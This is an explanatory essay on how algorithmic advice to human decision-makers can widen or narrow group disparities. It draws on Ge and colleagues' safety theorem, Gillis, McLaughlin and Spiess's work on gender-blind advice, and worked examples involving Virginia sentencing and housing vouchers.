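Ge and colleagues sort people into types, where everyone of the same type has the same file apart from group membership. Let h(x,s) be the rate at which the official, without advice, approves people of type x in group s, and let r(x,s) be the rate the algorithm recommends. S=1 is the group that fares worse under the official's own decisions. Theorem 1 in the paper shows that advice is safe exactly when it meets three conditions:

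- r(x,1) ≥ h(x,1) for every type x
- r(x,0) ≤ h(x,0) for every type x
- the overall gap in the advice is no larger than the overall gap in the official's own decisions

The first two ensure that the advice recommends approval at least as often as the official would alone for the group that fares worse, and no more often for the group that fares better. The group that was behind therefore can't fall further behind, however the official combines the advice with their own judgement.

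The second group could end up far ahead, though. Advice of 35% for the first group and 65% for the second changes both rates in the permitted direction, but an official who followed all of it would create a 30-point gap the other way. The third condition rules this out. It still permits advice of 40% and 60%, which would reverse the original gap without widening it, because the guarantee limits only the gap's size.

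The advice has to be on the inner side for every type, not just on average. Suppose half of the protected applicants for housing vouchers have waited more than a year. Officials approve 60% of those applicants and 20% of the other protected applicants, or 40% overall, compared with 60% of the unprotected group. Advice to approve 90% of the protected applicants with long waits and 10% of those with shorter waits would raise the protected group's overall rate to 50%. But if officials followed the advice only for those with shorter waits, that rate would fall to 35%, and the gap between the groups would grow from 20 points to 25.

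Ge and colleagues measure the gap among people who deserve approval, such as borrowers who would repay, so their theorem is about equal opportunity. They also show that advice with equal decision rates can backfire, but they don't state the theorem for equal decision rates. The same proof works there because it only requires that each group's overall rate be a weighted average of the rates for its types.

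The guarantee also covers people who follow advice at random, follow it only when it is close to their own view, or compromise between the two. It is weaker when the analyst misjudges the official's own rates. If each estimate is within ε of the truth, the gap can grow by at most 4ε, so errors of 3 points could let it grow by up to 12 points.

Advice is also harder to design when officials differ in leniency. Suppose one official approves 40% of protected applicants and 60% of others, while a stricter colleague approves 20% and 35%. Advice that cannot widen either official's gap has to recommend approval for at least 40% of protected applicants and at most 35% of others, which favours the protected group by at least 5 points. The agency could instead give each official separate advice, but similar applicants would then get different recommendations depending on who handled their cases.

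### What safety costs

For an official who already treats the groups equally, the only safe advice is to carry on as before. Any change would open a gap if the official made it for only one group. Before Kentucky's bail law, judges treated low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races about the same, so no recommendation to change could have been guaranteed not to widen the gap.

Safe advice also has to leave some mistakes uncorrected. It can tell an official to approve more deserving people from the group that fares worse, or fewer undeserving people from the group that fares better. It can't correct an official who would refuse a deserving person from the group that fares better or approve an undeserving person from the other group. Still, Ge and colleagues prove that if an official treats the groups unequally and makes at least some mistakes that safe advice can correct, some safe advice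 is more accurate than the official.

They also prove that in some cases no advice can be safe, fair on its own and at least as accurate as the official. In their example, they measure accuracy by squared error, the average squared difference between a person's chance of approval and the right answer (1 for approval, 0 for refusal). If the file contains only group membership, this error is smallest when each group's approval rate equals the share of its members who deserve approval.

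Suppose two groups are the same size. In the first, 90% deserve approval and the official approves 90%. In the second, 10% deserve approval and the official approves 5%. The official's error is about 0.091. Any advice to approve both groups at the same rate has an error of at least 0.25. Advice to approve 90% of the first group and 10% of the second is safe and slightly more accurate than the official, but it leaves a gap of 80 points between the groups' approval rates.

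This example tells us less about safety than it seems to, because any equal advice would be less accurate than this official, whether or not it was safe. But safety can also cause the conflict, as in the following example, which is not from the paper. Suppose 98% of one group and 45% of the other deserve approval, and the official approves 60% and 40%. Advice of 71.5% for both groups would be slightly more accurate than the official, but it is unsafe because it is above 60%. The best safe, equal advice is 60% for both, which is less accurate than the official.

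Ge and colleagues conclude that accurate and safe advice may be better than advice that is fair on its own. This makes sense if the agency cares only about the final decisions. But a public agency would struggle to defend officially recommending 90% for one group and 10% for the other, and officials might take the recommendation as approval of the existing gap in their decisions.

### A simulation with Virginia's judges

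Ge and colleagues tested their method on Virginia sentencing records from 2000 to 2004. They used 15,106 cases from before the state introduced its risk scores to model how each judge decided without advice, and 7,327 later cases to model when each judge followed it. They then simulated how 170 judges would respond to different kinds of advice. The favourable decision was a reduced sentence, and the study counted a defendant as deserving one if they would not be convicted of another felony within three years of release.

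| Simulated advice | Judges whose racial gap widened |
|---|---|
| Safe advice | 2 of 170 |
| The most accurate advice | 54% |
| The most accurate advice that is fair on its own | 14% |

The fair advice narrowed the gap on average, but it also made 27% of the judges less accurate. Ge and colleagues examined 21 judges whose gaps widened under every kind of advice except the safe kind. These judges were more likely to follow lenient advice when the defendant was white. Safe advice cannot widen the gap in this way because it is never more lenient towards white defendants than the judge already was.

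The result for safe advice is close to what the theorem guarantees, so it adds little evidence. The researchers used the same model of each judge to design the advice and to represent the judge's own decisions, so the simulation can't show what happens when the model is wrong. The model could easily be wrong, since there were fewer than 90 earlier cases per judge on average. The researchers also assumed that judges would follow new advice in the same cases where they had followed the old scores.

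The figures for the other kinds of advice are more useful, because they suggest that fair advice can widen the gap, given how judges actually follow advice. They also need some caution, because in the same analysis the scores that Virginia used widened the gap for nearly every judge, whereas Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence of a wider racial gap across the state.

Safe advice may also have to treat people differently by race. Advice that ignores race has to fall between the judge's rates for Black and white defendants of each type. If white defendants fare better overall, no such advice is safe for a type in which the judge is more lenient towards Black defendants.

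### Advice that leaves out group membership

Many organisations remove group membership from their algorithms so that the predictions treat similar people alike. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2023) shows that this can fail when a person makes the final decision. In the paper's model, the person combines the algorithm's advice with what they already believe.

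Suppose a recruiter has to predict candidates' scores on a test, and believes that men average 70 and women 50, when the true averages are 66 and 62. The recruiter then learns from gender-blind advice that similar candidates average 64. They had expected an overall average of 60, so they raise their estimates for everyone, but the 20-point gap between their predictions for men and women remains because the advice gave them no information about that difference.

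Advice that uses gender gives the recruiter the two separate averages. On average, the recruiter's new gap is then

new gap = (1 − w) · believed gap + w · true gap

Here w is the weight the recruiter gives to the advice:

w = mτ² / (σ² + mτ²)

Here m is the number of past candidates of each gender used to calculate the averages, σ measures how much individual scores vary, and τ measures how unsure the recruiter is about each group's average. With m=16, σ=20 and τ=5, w is one half. The recruiter then predicts 68 for men and 56 for women, so the gap falls to 12 points. With 144 past candidates of each gender, w would be 0.9 and the gap would fall to 5.6 points.

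| Who makes the prediction | Advice ignores gender | Advice uses gender |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm alone | 0 | 4 |
| The recruiter, with advice (w = ½) | 20 | 12 |

Ignoring gender removes the gap when the algorithm decides alone, but when the recruiter decides, it leaves a larger gap than advice that uses gender. The recruiter is also more accurate after advice that uses gender, with predictions off by 2 points for men and 6 for women, compared with 6 and 10 after advice that ignores gender.

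The zero in the table applies to men and women who are alike in every other respect. Across whole groups, an algorithm that ignores group membership can widen a gap even when it decides alone. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), removing race, ethnicity and gender from a hiring algorithm cut the Black or Hispanic share of selected applicants from 24% to 14%, which was still above the 10% among applicants selected by human recruiters.

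Advice that uses group membership narrows the gap only if the gap comes from an exaggerated belief about the groups rather than from dislike, and if the recruiter will revise that belief. If the recruiter underestimates a real difference between the groups, such advice will widen the gap in their predictions.

### Testing the effect on people

Gillis and colleagues tested the idea with 1,241 people who predicted how others had done on a six-question maths test and earned more for accurate predictions. Each participant saw up to 12 profiles giving a test-taker's age, gender and education, along with an average score. Depending on the condition, this average covered all other test-takers, those in the same age range, or those with the same age range and level of education. Half of the conditions gave a separate average for each gender. The averages came from a study of 207 men and 189 women.

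Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) had registered the plan under the same title. They assigned the most participants to the two conditions with averages by age because their pilot suggested that they would have a 90% chance of detecting a 6-point effect with 750 people.

When the averages ignored gender, participants predicted higher scores for men in all three versions, although women had scored higher. With separate averages for each gender, the difference between the predicted scores for men and women was too small to distinguish from zero.

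The profiles in these preliminary results are weighted to match the original test-takers, among whom women were less likely than men to have a degree. Without the weights, the profiles were balanced by age and education, and participants rated men and women about equally when the averages ignored gender. Separate averages for men and women led them to rate women higher. So participants did not have the bias in the model, which is the belief that a woman would do worse than a man with the same profile. They had underestimated the performance of educated women, especially older ones.

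The experiment therefore shows that information about groups can correct a mistaken belief, but it supports the model only loosely. The result also depends on the measure of fairness. The same advice removed the overall gap between men and women but created one between men and women with similar profiles.

People may also react to knowing that an algorithm ignores group membership. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Wömmel, 2024) registered an experiment to isolate this reaction. Participants would estimate the performance of eight workers, see an algorithm's predictions, revise their estimates and choose whom to hire. Everyone would see the same predictions, but some would learn that the algorithm had used gender and others that it had not. A third group would learn that the algorithm had not used whether the worker's birth month was odd or even, to check whether people react to any omission.

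Wömmel (2025) concludes in *On Human Factors in Machine Fairness* that adding fairness measures to advice tools can backfire, because people then use the algorithm less and their own discrimination returns.

### When people move away from the advice

Ge and colleagues write that their guarantee holds for arbitrary patterns of compliance, but it assumes that every decision falls between the person's own view and the advice. The recruiter in the Gillis model can break this assumption while reasoning correctly. The recruiter expected 70 from a man and saw an average of 64, but raised the estimate for men above 70 because 64 was better than the 60 expected for both groups together.

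In that example the gap stayed the same, but it can also grow. Suppose the recruiter is certain that women average 50 and unsure about men. On learning from a large sample that the overall average is 64, the recruiter will conclude that men average 78, since 78 and 50 average 64. The gap has grown from 20 points to 28, even though 64 lies between the recruiter's original estimates for men and women, as the theorem requires. This example, which is in neither paper, suggests that it is safer to give officials a recommendation about a particular case than a statistic to interpret. Even then, officials may read more into a recommendation than the agency intended.

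### Corrections that aim at equal outcomes

Ge and colleagues' theorem can be extended to advice that aims at equal outcomes, such as the corrections from Ravishankar's network. Their paper does not study such advice or include this extension.

In the original housing example, a voucher raises anyone's chance of finding a home by 60 points. The voucher rate for protected applicants must be 10 points higher than the rate for other applicants to offset landlords' reluctance. The table shows what would happen at three agencies if officials followed the advice for everyone. Each pair of rates lists other applicants first, then protected applicants.

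| Officials' own rates | Advice | Decision gap | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 50% and 60% | 20 → 10 | 18 → 0 |
| 50% and 45% | 50% and 60% | 5 → 10 | 9 → 0 |
| 50% and 55% | 50% and 50% | 5 → 0 | 3 → 6 |

At the first agency, the advice goes past equal decision rates, but the original theorem still applies because the new 10-point lead is smaller than the old 20-point gap. At the second agency, the lead is larger than the officials' own gap, so the guarantee for decisions fails. This is unavoidable because the advice is designed to widen the decision gap in order to close the outcome gap. At the third agency, the advice meets all three of the theorem's conditions for decisions, yet it doubles the outcome gap by removing a lead that had partly offset landlords' behaviour.

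An agency that wants equal outcomes therefore has to restate the conditions. It defines S=1 as the group that finds homes less often under the officials' own decisions. For every type of applicant, the advice must not lower this group's voucher rate or raise the other group's. If officials follow all the advice, the outcome gap must be no larger than it is now. The original proof then works for outcomes, provided that a voucher always improves a family's chances of finding a home and that these chances don't depend on how many other families receive vouchers.

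Advice that would equalize outcomes if officials followed all of it can still widen the gap if they follow only part of it. At the first agency, advice to approve 60% of other applicants and 70% of protected ones gives protected applicants the 10-point lead needed for equal outcomes. But if officials followed the advice only for other applicants, they would approve 60% of them and 30% of protected applicants, and the outcome gap would grow from 18 points to 24.

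The conditions on each type of applicant depend only on the fact that a voucher helps, not on how much it helps. So an agency that misjudges the size of the effect may leave part of the gap open or overshoot, but its advice can't push the disadvantaged group further behind.

Selective compliance can also take an agency over or under budget. Suppose the first agency has 1,000 applicants in each group and 800 vouchers. Advice of 35% for the others and 45% for the protected group would equalise outcomes using all 800 vouchers. If officials followed the advice only for protected applicants, they would promise 950 vouchers. If they followed it only for the others, they would promise 650. Either way, the outcome gap would halve to 9 points, but in the first case the agency would have to find another 150 vouchers or break its promises.

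An analyst can check a correction from the network against these conditions by looking at whose chances it changes. A correction that only raises protected applicants' chances meets the conditions for each type. So does one that only lowers husbands' chances in the census data, where men are the group ahead. A correction that raises everyone's chances in a postcode where many protected applicants live does not meet the conditions, because some residents belong to the other group and officials might follow the advice only for those residents.
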